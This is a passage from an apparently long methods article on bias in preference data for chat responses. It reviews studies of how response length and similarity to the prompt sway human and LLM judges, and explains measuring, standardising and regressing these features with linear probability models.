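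| Repeats the query | do goldfish grow | Mostly 3 from Gemma; Mistral and Qwen were much less affected |

Gemma's results are the clearest sign of a bias, because it rated a passage that repeated the question higher than one that answered it. Repeating the question's words without answering it had little effect on Qwen's ratings, so not all language models have this bias.

Yu and colleagues also conclude that the models undervalue an answer that avoids the query's words. This is less convincing, because a passage with one useful sentence followed by irrelevant text arguably deserves a 1 or a 2. A fairer test would compare two inserted answers with the same meaning, one using the query's words and one avoiding them.

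In a separate experiment, the researchers had Gemini rewrite passages to be shorter, longer, or in the active or passive voice, and kept only the rewrites that Gemini judged to have the same meaning. All four models gave the shorter versions lower labels. Lengthening a passage raised its label if it had started low, but could reduce it if it had started high. Some of this pattern is expected, because labels at either end of the scale can only move towards the middle. Changing the voice made almost no difference.

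The shorter versions may also have lost some of the query's words or useful details that Gemini did not detect, so the experiment does not fully separate length from word overlap. Yu and colleagues report these results as shifts between labels and give no single effect size to compare with the coefficients from PRISM.

### Why relevance labels are not preference labels

A relevance judge decides only whether a passage is relevant to a query. This is a narrower question than which of two chat responses is better. Many of the passages a relevance judge sees are irrelevant, whereas two responses from modern chatbots are nearly always both about the prompt. Repeating the prompt therefore adds little evidence of relevance, and it might even count against a response if the grader finds the repetition tedious.

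Yu and colleagues also tested pairs of passages, but without the inserted sentences. They showed each pair in both orders, and the models gave contradictory answers for 24% to 45% of pairs. When a model chose the same passage both times, it chose the more relevant one in 85% to 93% of pairs. A judge that overrates single passages may therefore still rank two passages correctly, so the errors with inserted queries don't show how large the effect on pairwise choices would be.

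Alaofi and colleagues tested models that were available in mid-2024, and Yu and colleagues tested very small ones, so current frontier models may be much harder to fool. Alaofi and colleagues also note earlier evidence that matching words influence human assessors, so the weakness may not be unique to models.

### A dataset where similarity barely differs

Oprea and Bâra measured how similar responses were to their prompts in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, using the same embedding model as Chen and colleagues. The similarity distributions for chosen and rejected responses were almost identical, both peaking at about 0.75 to 0.85. This seems to contradict PRISM, where responses more similar to the prompt got higher ratings.

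However, chosen and rejected responses can have almost the same distribution of similarity scores even when the chosen response scores higher in every pair. Suppose the chosen responses in three pairs score 0.62, 0.74 and 0.86, and the rejected ones score 0.60, 0.72 and 0.84. The two sets cover almost the same range, but the chosen response scores 0.02 higher in each pair. To detect this, an analyst has to subtract one score from the other within each pair, as Chen and colleagues did when they compared answers within each conversation.

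The format of the data may also have hidden a difference. Anthropic's dataset stores each response together with the conversation before it, which is the same for both responses in a pair. The texts that Oprea and Bâra measured averaged about 950 characters, which suggests that their length figures include this shared conversation. If their similarity scores include it too, each prompt was partly compared with itself. That would raise all the scores and make the two groups look alike.

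Similarity to the prompt helped predict people's choices. The researchers' best reward model predicted the chosen response in 72% of pairs from the text alone. Adding the similarity score raised this to 77%, while adding length instead raised it to 75%. With similarity, length, toxicity and refusals all included, accuracy reached 83%.

Oprea and Bâra attribute the gain in accuracy to combinations of features, but small, consistent differences within pairs would be a simpler explanation. Either way, the gain shows that similarity helps predict preferences, but not whether people preferred the more similar response or the less similar one, so it cannot confirm the positive coefficient from PRISM.

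### Chatbots that mirror the user

Experiments on style have given mixed results, and their evidence is less direct than it seems. In *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants* (Metcalf, Theobald and colleagues, 2019), 20 people talked to a voice assistant that a researcher secretly controlled. In the mirroring condition, the researcher scored how chatty each request was and chose an equally chatty reply. On average, participants rated the assistant's likability and trustworthiness at 4.0 out of 7 before the study and 4.46 afterwards.

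The rise may have had other causes. Every participant tried a chatty assistant and a terse one before the mirroring one, and there was no comparison group without mirroring. People may have grown used to the assistant or enjoyed the last task more. Chattiness also changes length, so matching the user's style in this study partly meant matching how much the user said. For example, the terse reply to a question about the next meeting was "2 P.M.", while the chatty one was a full sentence.

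Brandt and Wang ran a larger, randomised experiment with 162 American adults, who each chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half the participants, before each reply, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and prompted the chatbot to adjust its style. For the other half, the chatbot kept a friendly, moderately formal style throughout.

People were more satisfied with the chatbot that kept one style, by about a third of a standard deviation. They even rated it as more adaptive to them, at 4.14 out of 5 against 3.74 for the mirroring version. The researchers suspect that constant adjustments made the mirroring chatbot seem inconsistent.

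The software hardly produced a matching style, so the result does not show that people dislike one. On average, the two chatbots matched their users' function words equally well. The mirroring version only kept the match from declining during the conversation. The chatbots differed more clearly in whether they kept receiving new instructions about their style. Brandt and Wang also review earlier studies in which matching the user's language increased trust, particularly among users with a considerate, less involved style of conversation.

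Neither experiment had people choose between two responses to the same prompt, so neither provides a figure for adjusting preference labels for style.

### How far the evidence goes

Reasonable evidence supports the claim that people give higher ratings to responses that are more similar to their prompt, but nearly all of it comes from PRISM. The responses in PRISM were short, with a median of 57 words, and the length limit cut off 13% of them mid-sentence. Longer answers from current models may show a different pattern. The evidence on length is much broader and comes from several datasets and from experiments that changed how much a model wrote.

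The embedding scores in PRISM combine repeating the prompt's words with sharing its subject, so it remains open whether people reward the repetition itself. Experiments on LLM judges of search results show that repeating the query's words can raise a passage's label without improving the passage. The effect ranges from severe to slight depending on the model, and none of these experiments covers choices between chat responses.

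## Measuring length and similarity and putting them on one scale

Before fitting a regression, an analyst has to turn "longer" and "more similar to the prompt" into numbers. Each phrase has several reasonable definitions, and the choice affects the coefficients and what they mean.

### Characters, words or tokens

For ordinary prose, the unit of length hardly changes the regression's predictions. Oprea and Bâra give the average gap between chosen and rejected responses as 16 characters, or 2.87 words, which is about 5.6 characters per word. The coefficient per word would therefore be about 5.6 times the coefficient per character.

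The unit of length matters more when responses contain code, tables or web addresses, where one "word" can be dozens of characters. It also matters across languages, because the same sentence can take 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens in some languages as in English, according to evidence cited in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026). A raw difference in tokens would exaggerate the length gaps between responses in those languages.

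### Raw, logarithmic and relative differences

A raw difference gives every extra word the same weight. But 20 extra tokens are hardly noticeable in a response of 500, while they double a response of 20. Li and colleagues therefore divide the difference by the combined length:

relative difference = (A − B) / (A + B)

The difference in length divided by the combined length is −20 / 1,020, or −0.02, for responses of 500 and 520 tokens, and −20 / 60, or −0.33, for responses of 20 and 40 tokens. The logarithmic difference, ln A − ln B, also depends only on the ratio of the two lengths.

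| Length of A | Length of B | Raw difference | Logarithmic difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 520 | −20 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| 20 | 40 | −20 | −0.69 | −0.33 |
| 400 | 200 | +200 | +0.69 | +0.33 |
| 800 | 200 | +600 | +1.39 | +0.60 |
| 1,600 | 200 | +1,400 | +2.08 | +0.78 |

The logarithmic and relative differences both build in diminishing returns, because each extra word counts for less as A grows. On the logarithmic scale every doubling adds the same 0.69. On the relative scale each further doubling adds less than the one before, and the total never reaches 1. The two scales are nearly proportional when the responses are close in length, so the choice between them matters mainly when one response is several times longer than the other. (AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard, limits large differences with a tanh function instead.)

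Existing data can guide the choice of measure. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with word limits, each extra 100 words added less to the win rate than the previous 100. The first three gains were about 20, 26 and 21 points per doubling of length, so a logarithm describes them much better than a raw count. The win rate later fell, which a single coefficient on any of the three measures would miss because all three keep rising with length.

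Some datasets, such as Anthropic's, store the earlier conversation with each response. The analyst should exclude this text when measuring length, whichever measure they use. It cancels out of a raw difference, but not out of the other two measures. For example, responses of 100 and 200 words have a relative difference of −100 / 300, or −0.33. If each is stored with the same 800 words of conversation, the relative difference becomes −100 / 1,900, or −0.05.

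### Word overlap and TF-IDF

The simplest measure of prompt similarity is the share of the prompt's words that the response repeats. In the bread example, this is 6 / 9 for response A and 1 / 9 for response B. Another measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two texts together. Response A has 36 distinct words and the prompt has nine, and they share six. The two texts together therefore have 36 + 9 − 6 = 39 distinct words, and the index is 6 / 39, or 0.15.

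Both measures give "the" as much weight as "fridge". TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects this by multiplying each word's count by a weight that is larger for words found in fewer texts. Each text becomes a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, and the analyst compares two lists by their cosine similarity:

cosine = Σ *pᵢrᵢ* / (√Σ*pᵢ*² × √Σ*rᵢ*²)

Here *pᵢ* and *rᵢ* are the numbers for word *i* in the prompt and the response. The cosine is 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when the texts share no words. The weights depend on the collection of texts, so the table below uses plain word counts. The middle column shows response A without its second sentence, which is about storing bread.

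| Measure | Response A | A without the storage advice | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the prompt's words repeated | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Jaccard index | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Cosine of word counts | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

The storage advice lowers the Jaccard index and the cosine, although A still repeats the same six words. But adding words to a response can never lower the first measure, the share of the prompt that the response repeats, and will sometimes raise it by chance. An analyst could therefore find that longer responses are more similar to the prompt, or less similar, depending on the formula.

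All three measures also depend on what counts as a match. In this example, "goes" did not match "go". Software that reduces words to their stems would match them, and software that drops common words would leave B with no overlap.

### Embedding similarity

Embeddings can show that two texts share a subject even when they share no words. *Computing Embeddings*, part of the documentation for the Sentence Transformers software library, gives an example using all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the model that both Chen and colleagues and Oprea and Bâra used. The model turns each text into 384 numbers. "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!" have no words in common, but their cosine is 0.67. "He drove to the stadium" shares the word "the" with the first sentence, but their cosine is 0.10.

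Embedding similarity can also depend on length. Mitra and Kumar explain one way this happens. Many language models represent each token as a list of numbers, and the lists for all tokens tend to point partly in the same direction. Averaging over the tokens of a text keeps this common part, while the parts specific to each token increasingly cancel out. The averages for two long texts therefore look alike even if their contents are unrelated. For texts of *m* and *n* tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

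1 / (√(1 + *ρ*/*m*) × √(1 + *ρ*/*n*))

where *ρ* is the size of the token-specific part relative to the common part, with both sizes squared. Mitra and Kumar confirmed the pattern with random numbers, using settings that make *ρ* about 41. With that value and a prompt of 20 tokens, the formula gives a cosine of 0.42 for an unrelated response of 50 tokens, 0.52 for one of 200 and 0.56 for one of 800.

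The formula describes a language model's raw internal numbers. Developers train embedding models further so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and this training can weaken or remove the effect. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to the same length and measured the average cosine between their embeddings.

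| Model | Comments cut to 10 words | Comments cut to 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (not trained to compare texts) | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE (trained to compare texts) | 0.452 | 0.612 |

A third model, mpnet, which is also trained to compare texts, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. On answers from Stack Exchange, BGE's similarity barely changed with length, while mpnet's fell as length increased to about 40 words. So both the size and the direction of the effect depend on the model and the texts. Liu and Shu compared comments with one another and did not test all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so their figures cannot be used to correct a study of prompts and responses.

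Other evidence suggests that the content of the extra words matters more than their number. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026), the embeddings of different texts grew alike slowly when a sentence was repeated, and much faster when random sentences from scientific papers were joined. A long response that covers several subjects may therefore get a different similarity score from an equally long one that stays on the question. *ESimCSE* (2021) found that the difference in length between two sentences can matter too. An embedding model's errors depended on this difference, and a change to its training reduced the dependence by about 60%. Preference data could easily have the same problem, because prompts are often much shorter than responses.

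*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) correlated each number in the embeddings of 4,410 texts with the text's length relative to its original, and found no correlation strong enough to change the cosine much. But the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2, and chance alone would produce only about 0.015 with that many independent texts, so many of the numbers probably did vary slightly with length. Hundreds of slight dependences can add up to a larger effect on the cosine, which this test does not rule out.

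### How a link between the measures changes the coefficients

Suppose 100 extra words add 0.02 to the similarity score regardless of their content, and graders reward each 0.01 of real similarity with one percentage point. If two responses have the same score but one is 100 words longer, the longer one is really 0.02 less similar, and graders will mark it down by two points. The regression attributes those two points to length, so its length coefficient is two points too low per 100 words. With a measure that falls as responses grow, such as the Jaccard index, the coefficient would be too high.

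An analyst can test whether a similarity measure depends on length by adapting a check that Liu and Shu applied to an earlier study. That study had concluded that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, compared with liberals' comments. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, and the random comments reproduced 81% of the supposed difference. For preference data, the analyst would replace each response with one of similar length written for a different prompt, then measure its similarity to the original prompt. If similarity still rises with length, the rise comes from the measure itself.

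### Responses longer than the input limit

Embedding models accept only a limited amount of text. The limit for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is 256 tokens, and the software discards any text beyond that. The Sentence Transformers documentation equates 512 tokens with about 300 to 400 English words, so 256 tokens is roughly 150 to 200 words. Hugging Face's *all mpnet base v2* gives a limit of 384 tokens for mpnet.

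The software cuts long texts without warning, so an analyst may never notice. The similarity score for a long response reflects only its opening, where a response is most likely to restate the question. Two responses with the same first 200 words would get the same score even if one continued for another thousand. Responses in PRISM are short, so the limit affects few of them, but it would affect many on Arena. If the analyst embeds the earlier conversation together with the response, the cut may remove the response altogether.

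Raising the limit is not a good solution. Aarsen explains in *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json*, a Hugging Face discussion, that the limit roughly matches the length of the training texts. In his test on a search task, raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens lowered the model's score from 0.472 to 0.461. Lowering it to 32 raised the score to 0.597, but this may not hold for chat responses. Search results can often be recognised from their first lines, while a chat response may change subject later.

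A model trained on longer texts is a better choice. Analysts can also split each response into parts and average their similarity to the prompt. Taking the highest similarity instead would give longer responses more chances of a high score.

### Three ways to standardise

A coefficient per word and a coefficient per unit of cosine are hard to compare. One extra word is a tiny change, while a full unit of cosine separates identical texts from unrelated ones. Standardising replaces both units with standard deviations. For a difference *d* = A − B, measured in *n* pairs with average *d̄*, the formulas are:

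*s* = √(Σ(*dᵢ* − *d̄*)² / (*n* − 1))

standardised difference = *dᵢ* / *s*

Suppose the standard deviation in the invented dataset is 120 words for the length difference and 0.10 for the similarity difference. The first row's differences of +120 words and +0.05 then become +1.0 and +0.5.

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, standardise in a different order. They first give each feature an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across single responses, and then subtract one response's value from the other's. The averages cancel in the subtraction, so the only change is that the divisor is now the standard deviation among responses, *s*ᵣ, instead of among differences. If the two responses in a pair have equally variable lengths with correlation *r*, then

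*s* = *s*ᵣ × √(2(1 − *r*))

The two divisors are equal when *r* is 0.5. When prompts largely determine length, *r* is higher and differences in length vary less than the lengths themselves.

Chen and colleagues subtract the prompt's average from each response's value, then divide by the standard deviation of the results. With two responses per prompt, each value differs from the average by half the difference between the two, so one unit is half as large as under the first method.

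The table shows the three methods applied to the invented dataset, assuming that single responses have a standard deviation of 100 words. The last column also assumes that 120 extra words raise A's chance of winning by 6 percentage points.

| Method | Words in one unit | A difference of +120 words becomes | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the difference by its standard deviation | 120 | 1.0 | 6 points |
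| Standardise each response, then subtract | 100 | 1.2 | 5 points |
| Subtract the prompt's average, then divide | 60 | 2.0 | 3 points |

All three methods describe the same effect and give the same predictions. "Three points per standard deviation" in one paper may therefore be the same finding as "six points per standard deviation" in another, and a reader cannot tell unless both papers report which standard deviation they used. For pairs, the first method is the easiest to explain, and it is the only one that works for the relative difference, since a single response has no relative difference.

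### Why zero should keep its meaning

Many programs subtract the average when they standardise a variable. This step, called centring, is usually a mistake when the variable is a difference between two responses. Zero should mean that the responses are equally long, so that the intercept gives A's chance of winning when neither has an advantage.

Suppose response A is 30 words longer than response B on average. After centring, zero means that A is 30 words longer, and a pair in which A is 10 words longer has a value of −20. Swapping the responses in that pair should only reverse the sign, but the centred value changes from −20 to −40. In a linear regression with an intercept, centring changes the intercept but not the other coefficients. Without an intercept, it can change the coefficients.

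Centring does the most damage when the analyst has subtracted the rejected response's length from the chosen response's length. Oprea and Bâra report an average difference of 2.87 words, which is the evidence that people chose longer responses, and centring would set it to zero.

Subtracting the prompt's average, as Chen and colleagues do, causes no such problem because it takes the same number from both responses' values and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

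### The objection to standardised coefficients

Standardising makes the units comparable within one dataset but doesn't make the coefficients comparable between datasets, because a feature's standard deviation depends on the dataset. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) rejected standardised coefficients as measures of effect for this reason in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*.

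The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* illustrates the objection with simulated data. In two populations, one extra unit of a variable raises the outcome by exactly 2, but the variable's standard deviation is 5 in one population and 9 in the other, so the effect per standard deviation is 10 in the first and 18 in the second. Larger samples only estimate these misleading numbers more precisely. Standardizing can also reverse the order of two effects. An effect of 1 per unit with a standard deviation of 9 becomes 9 per standard deviation, which is larger than the 8 produced by an effect of 2 per unit with a standard deviation of 4.

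Comparing standardised length coefficients across preference datasets can be misleading because designers often restrict length. Suppose 100 extra words raise the chance of winning by 5 percentage points in each of two datasets. The standard deviation of length differences is 60 words in the first dataset, which has a strict word limit, and 240 words in the second, which has no limit. The standardised coefficients are then 3 and 12 points, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the second group of graders cared four times as much about length.

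The usual solution is to report raw units as well, which solves most of the problem for length. "Five points per 100 words" means the same in both datasets if the effect is roughly linear. Raw units help less for similarity. Liu and Shu found that random pairs of Reddit comments had an average cosine of 0.92 with DeBERTa, 0.52 with BGE and 0.11 with mpnet, so a difference of 0.10 means something different for each model. Comparing similarity coefficients across studies requires at least the same embedding model.

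Comparisons within one dataset have a weaker version of the same problem. If length has the larger standardised coefficient, typical differences in length were associated with larger changes in the labels than typical differences in similarity were. This result describes those responses, but similarity might have a larger coefficient in a dataset where it varied more.

A standard deviation can also be a poor guide to a typical difference when a few pairs have very large gaps. In 1991, Greenland and colleagues suggested using the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, in such cases. In Oprea and Bâra's data, most length differences were near zero and a few were very large.

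### A checklist before fitting

These steps need only the prompts and responses, so an analyst can complete them before looking at any labels.

1. Count how many responses exceed the embedding model's input limit.
2. Plot the length difference against the similarity difference. Look for extreme values, for curves, and for missing combinations, such as responses that are longer but less similar to the prompt.
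3. Report the correlation between the two differences. Oprea and Bâra plotted length against similarity for single responses and found a weak positive relationship, but a regression on pairs depends on how the differences are related.
4. Report both standard deviations in raw units, so that readers can convert the coefficients.
5. Write down the final definitions, including the unit of length, the transformation, the embedding model and the treatment of responses that are empty or too long.

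The last step matters because three units, three transformations and three similarity measures already give 27 possible regressions. An analyst who tries them all and reports the largest effect will probably exaggerate it. Chen and colleagues wrote a time-stamped plan before fitting any model of the ratings. They later replaced one feature, a readability score, after finding that many responses broke off mid-sentence. They based this change only on the texts and listed it in the paper. They also disclosed that they had checked how length related to ratings before writing the plan, so they do not present the length effect as a discovery.

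## Fitting and reading a linear probability model

A linear probability model (LPM) is an ordinary regression with a 0/1 outcome. For preference labels, it predicts the probability that the grader chooses response A:

P(A chosen) = *a* + *b*₁ × (length difference) + *b*₂ × (similarity difference) + *c* × (trait difference)

Software fits the equation by ordinary least squares. It subtracts each predicted probability from the label, squares the differences, and picks the intercept and coefficients that minimize their sum.

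With standardised covariates, a *b*₁ of 0.08 means that one extra standard deviation of length adds 8 percentage points to A's predicted chance of winning.

The trait is any other property the analyst wants to study, such as warmth. For a yes-or-no trait, such as whether a response contains a table, the difference is +1 if only A has one, −1 if only B has one, and 0 otherwise. A's chance of winning changes by *c* when the difference goes from 0 to +1, and by 2*c* when it goes from −1 to +1. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports the change from −1 to +1, at a fixed length difference. It uses a logistic equation but states the result as a probability. Two papers could therefore report figures for the same trait that differ by a factor of two, if one measures the change from 0 and the other from −1.

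The worked example below leaves out the trait. An LPM can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1 for pairs with extreme predictor values, which is one reason to consider a logistic model instead.

### What the intercept measures

The intercept *a* is the predicted probability that A wins when all the differences are zero. If A is always the response on the left, and a coin toss decides which response goes there, *a* should be 0.5 unless there is position bias, a tendency to choose one side regardless of what is there. With 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error of *a* is about 1.5 percentage points, so an estimate of 0.53 would be weak evidence of position bias and 0.56 would be strong evidence.

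LLM judges often have a position bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing judges, compares their verdicts on each pair in both orders. When judging overall quality, they chose the first position in both orders for 16.4% of comparisons and the second position in both orders for 5.4%. If the remaining verdicts were split evenly between the positions, the intercept would be just over 0.55.

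The intercept has a different meaning if A is always a particular kind of response. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses this in a logistic regression on the length difference, where the intercept gives the result at equal length. On pairs about utilitarianism, all the reward models favoured the longer candidate, but their accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of their raw accuracy. The method failed for sentences that differed only in a pronoun. Swapping the pronoun changed the length by the same amount in every pair, so a regression could not separate the effect of length from the intercept.

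### Entering each pair twice

Some datasets list a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. If the analyst always makes the chosen one A, every label is 1, so the labels have no variation for the regression to explain. The analyst can fix this by swapping A and B in a random half of the pairs, or by entering every pair twice, the second time with A and B swapped. With double entry, a row with a length difference of +120, a similarity difference of +0.05 and a label of 1 gets a second row with −120, −0.05 and 0.

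Mirroring forces the intercept to be exactly 0.5, because every win for A now has a matching loss, so it hides any position bias. It also counts each pair twice, so software that treats the 2,000 rows from 1,000 pairs as independent will report a standard error about 30% too small. Clustering by pair, explained below, corrects this.

Showing a judge the same pair again in the opposite order produces a new label. Both labels concern the same texts, so the analyst should still cluster standard errors by pair.

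### The joint estimate by hand

In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, one unit of length is 120 words and one unit of similarity is 0.10. Suppose the two standardised differences have a correlation of 0.4. A regression on length alone gives a slope of 0.100, and a regression on similarity alone gives 0.082. (The 6 points per 120 words in the section on measurement was only for illustrating units.)

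These three numbers are enough to find the joint coefficients. At the least-squares solution, the errors have no remaining straight-line relationship with either covariate. If they still rose with length, a larger length coefficient would fit better. This condition gives one equation for each covariate, known as the normal equations:

0.100 = *b*₁ + 0.4*b*₂

0.082 = 0.4*b*₁ + *b*₂

Multiplying the second equation by 0.4 gives 0.0328 = 0.16*b*₁ + 0.4*b*₂. Subtracting this from the first leaves 0.0672 = 0.84*b*₁, so *b*₁ = 0.08. The second equation then gives *b*₂ = 0.082 − 0.032 = 0.05.

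The first equation also explains the other 2 points of the slope for length alone. A response that is one standard deviation longer than its rival is on average 0.4 standard deviations more similar to the prompt, which adds 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 to the slope when similarity is left out of the regression. In the same way, the slope for similarity alone includes 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032 that comes from length. In the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions*, Ding (2024) calls the regression that leaves out a variable the short regression and the one that includes both the long regression. If similarity is a mediator, the 10 points from the short regression on length are the total effect of writing more.

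To predict a single pair, the analyst puts its values into the equation. If A is 180 words longer than B (+1.5) and 0.05 less similar to the prompt (−0.5), the prediction is

0.5 + 0.08 × 1.5 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.595

A should win about 60 of every 100 such pairs.

### When a control changes the trait's coefficient

By the same arithmetic, controlling for length changes the coefficient on a trait by the length coefficient multiplied by how much longer responses tend to be per unit of the trait, given the other covariates. If either number is close to zero, the trait's coefficient changes little.

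*Play Favorites* (2025) tests whether LLM judges score their own model's responses higher than those responses deserve. The judges' scores rose with length, but adding length to the regression barely changed the estimated self-bias. We would expect this if, after accounting for the other variables in the regression, the judges' own models did not write much longer responses than other models did.

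In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, controlling for length made more difference for the model with a user description. On one measure of preference, its coefficient relative to the generic model went from −3.61 to −1.96 when the regression included length.

### The standard error

For two standardised covariates with correlation *r*, the standard error of either coefficient is

√(error variance / (*n* × (1 − *r*²)))

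A 0/1 label that is 1 half the time has a variance of 0.25. Length and similarity together explain 0.08² + 0.05² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.012 of that, which leaves an error variance of 0.238. The factor 1 − *r*² is 0.84, because similarity predicts 16% of the variation in length and only the rest helps to separate the two effects. The standard error is √(0.238 / (1000 × 0.84)), or about 0.017.

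The 95% interval is 4.6 to 11.4 points for length and 1.6 to 8.4 points for similarity. If the covariates had a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.4, the standard error would double to about 3.5 points, and the interval for similarity would include zero.

The estimates are too uncertain to conclude that length matters more than similarity in these data, although its coefficient is larger (8 points compared with 5). Samples that overstate one coefficient tend to understate the other, so the difference between them is less certain than either one. The difference is 3 points, and its standard error is 0.017 × √(2 × 1.4), or about 2.8 points.

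The two covariates also explain only about 5% (0.012 / 0.25) of the variation in the labels. This is normal for individual choices and does not make the coefficients wrong.

### Unequal error variance

The formula above assumes that the errors have the same variance in every pair, but a 0/1 label has less variance when graders' choices are more predictable. If A wins with probability *p*, the variance of the label is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair, 0.16 when A has an 80% chance of winning, and less than 0.05 when A has a 95% chance.

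Robust standard errors allow for this by using each pair's own error:

√(Σ*uᵢ*²*eᵢ*²) / Σ*uᵢ*²

Here *eᵢ* is the label minus the prediction, and *uᵢ* is the part of the pair's length difference that similarity does not predict. If every squared error were the same size, the formula would give the same answer as before. Software often labels these standard errors "HC", for heteroskedasticity-consistent, and Ding calls them Eicker–Huber–White.

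In the invented dataset, nearly all predictions are between 0.28 and 0.72, where the variance only ranges from 0.20 to 0.25. The robust and ordinary standard errors therefore differ by only a few per cent. The gap can be larger when many pairs have predictions near 0 or 1. Robust errors are easy to compute, so an LPM should always use them.

### Clustering

Robust standard errors still treat the labels as independent. Suppose the 1,000 labels came from 200 pairs, each judged by five graders. If one response contains an obvious mistake, all five graders will probably reject it, so the regression errors for those five labels are correlated.

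Clustered standard errors allow for this by adding up the products *uᵢeᵢ* within each cluster before squaring. When the products tend to have the same sign, the squared totals are larger than the separate squares would be. With *m* labels per pair and a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the variance of the coefficient grows by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With five graders and a correlation of 0.25, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. The variance doubles, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2, from 0.017 to 0.024. The 1,000 labels carry as much information as 500 independent ones. The interval for similarity widens to between 0.2 and 9.8 points and barely excludes zero.

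The same formula gives the correction for mirrored pairs. Mirroring a row reverses the signs of both *u* and *e*, so the product *ue* is the same in both rows. The correlation between the products is therefore 1, and clustering doubles the variance that software would report if it treated the 2,000 rows as independent.

Labels from the same grader also need clustering, because graders have different tastes. Someone who likes long responses more than average will choose A more often than predicted when A is longer, and less often when A is shorter. The products *uᵢeᵢ* are positive on average in both cases, so they do not cancel even if the grader favours neither side of the screen.

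Clustering the standard errors changes the estimated uncertainty around a coefficient, but not the coefficient itself. In *Scaling In, Not Up?* (Simons, 2026), GPT-5 interpreted a footnote in a 1975 sociology article five times in each of 90 runs, and LPMs estimated how the prompt's wording affected what the interpretations said. One common idea appeared in 94 of 225 interpretations from a four-step prompt and in 114 of 225 from a one-step prompt. Because the design is balanced, the LPM's average effect for the four-step prompt is the difference between the two shares, −8.9 percentage points, whether or not the standard errors are clustered by run.

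Clustering usually gives more cautious results, as Simons expects, but here it might make the standard error smaller. The prompt required the five interpretations in a run to take different angles, so an idea in one may have been less likely to appear in the others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared robust standard errors with standard errors clustered by conversation, which allow for related errors among the three answers in each conversation. Clustering increased most of the standard errors, but not all.

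### Fixed effects

If the data has one row per pair, subtracting B's values from A's already removes everything the two responses share, including the prompt's difficulty. Fixed effects for prompts, models or graders can remove more.

| Fixed effects for | What they remove | Comparisons left |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A tendency to choose A on a particular prompt | Different pairs of responses to the same prompt |
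| Model that wrote the response | Each model's average appeal | A model's longer responses against its own shorter ones |
| Grader | A grader's habit of choosing one side | Different pairs judged by the same grader |

Prompt fixed effects need several pairs per prompt. The invented dataset has only one, so 1,000 prompt intercepts would fit every label perfectly and the effect of length could not be estimated. In data with one row per response, however, prompt fixed effects are essential because they replace the subtraction. Chen and colleagues used conversation intercepts this way when they regressed PRISM ratings.

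Model fixed effects are covariates, one per model, that equal +1 if the model wrote A, −1 if it wrote B, and 0 if it wrote neither or both. Suppose model X usually writes 300 words, model Y usually writes 200, and X usually wins. A regression without model fixed effects may attribute the effect of X's quality to its length. With them, the length coefficient depends on whether X does better when it writes more than usual. If X always wrote 300 words and Y always wrote 200, their pairs could not help to estimate the effect of length, because neither model's length would vary.

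Grader fixed effects do not remove a grader's taste for length, because a grader who likes long responses chooses the longer one whether it is A or B. That taste affects the length coefficient, so the analyst has to let the coefficient vary between graders to measure it.

A small dataset may have too few observations to estimate hundreds of intercepts well. An alternative is a mixed-effects model, which pulls the intercepts of small groups towards the overall average. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) fits such models to differences between two responses, including their difference in length, and adds a term for presentation order when the grader is an LLM judge. For judgements from SciArena, the intercepts vary by question type and by the models that wrote the responses. A second dataset, ResearchQA, has only 169 observations and responses from two models, and the regression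 on its human votes includes intercepts only for the eight fields of research.

### Letting the length coefficient differ by task

So far the equation gives length the same effect everywhere. An interaction relaxes this. Suppose half of the 1,000 prompts are maths questions and half are open-ended. The analyst creates a variable, *open*, that is 1 for open-ended prompts and 0 for maths, and multiplies it by the length difference:

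P(A chosen) = *a* + *b*₁ × (length difference) + *b*₂ × (similarity difference) + *d* × (*open* × length difference)

If *b*₁ is 0.03 and *d* is 0.10, an extra standard deviation of length adds 3 percentage points on maths questions and 3 + 10 = 13 on open-ended ones. The average is still 8 points, which is too high for maths questions and too low for open-ended ones.

The coefficient *b*₁ was the average effect of length, but it is now the effect on maths questions alone. An analyst who overlooks this may report that controlling for task reduced the length effect from 8 points to 3. Coding *open* as +0.5 and −0.5 instead of 1 and 0 avoids the problem, because *b*₁ is then the midpoint between the length effects for the two tasks.

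A term for *open* by itself would allow A to win more often on open-ended prompts simply because A is on the left, so the term is useful only if position bias may differ between tasks.

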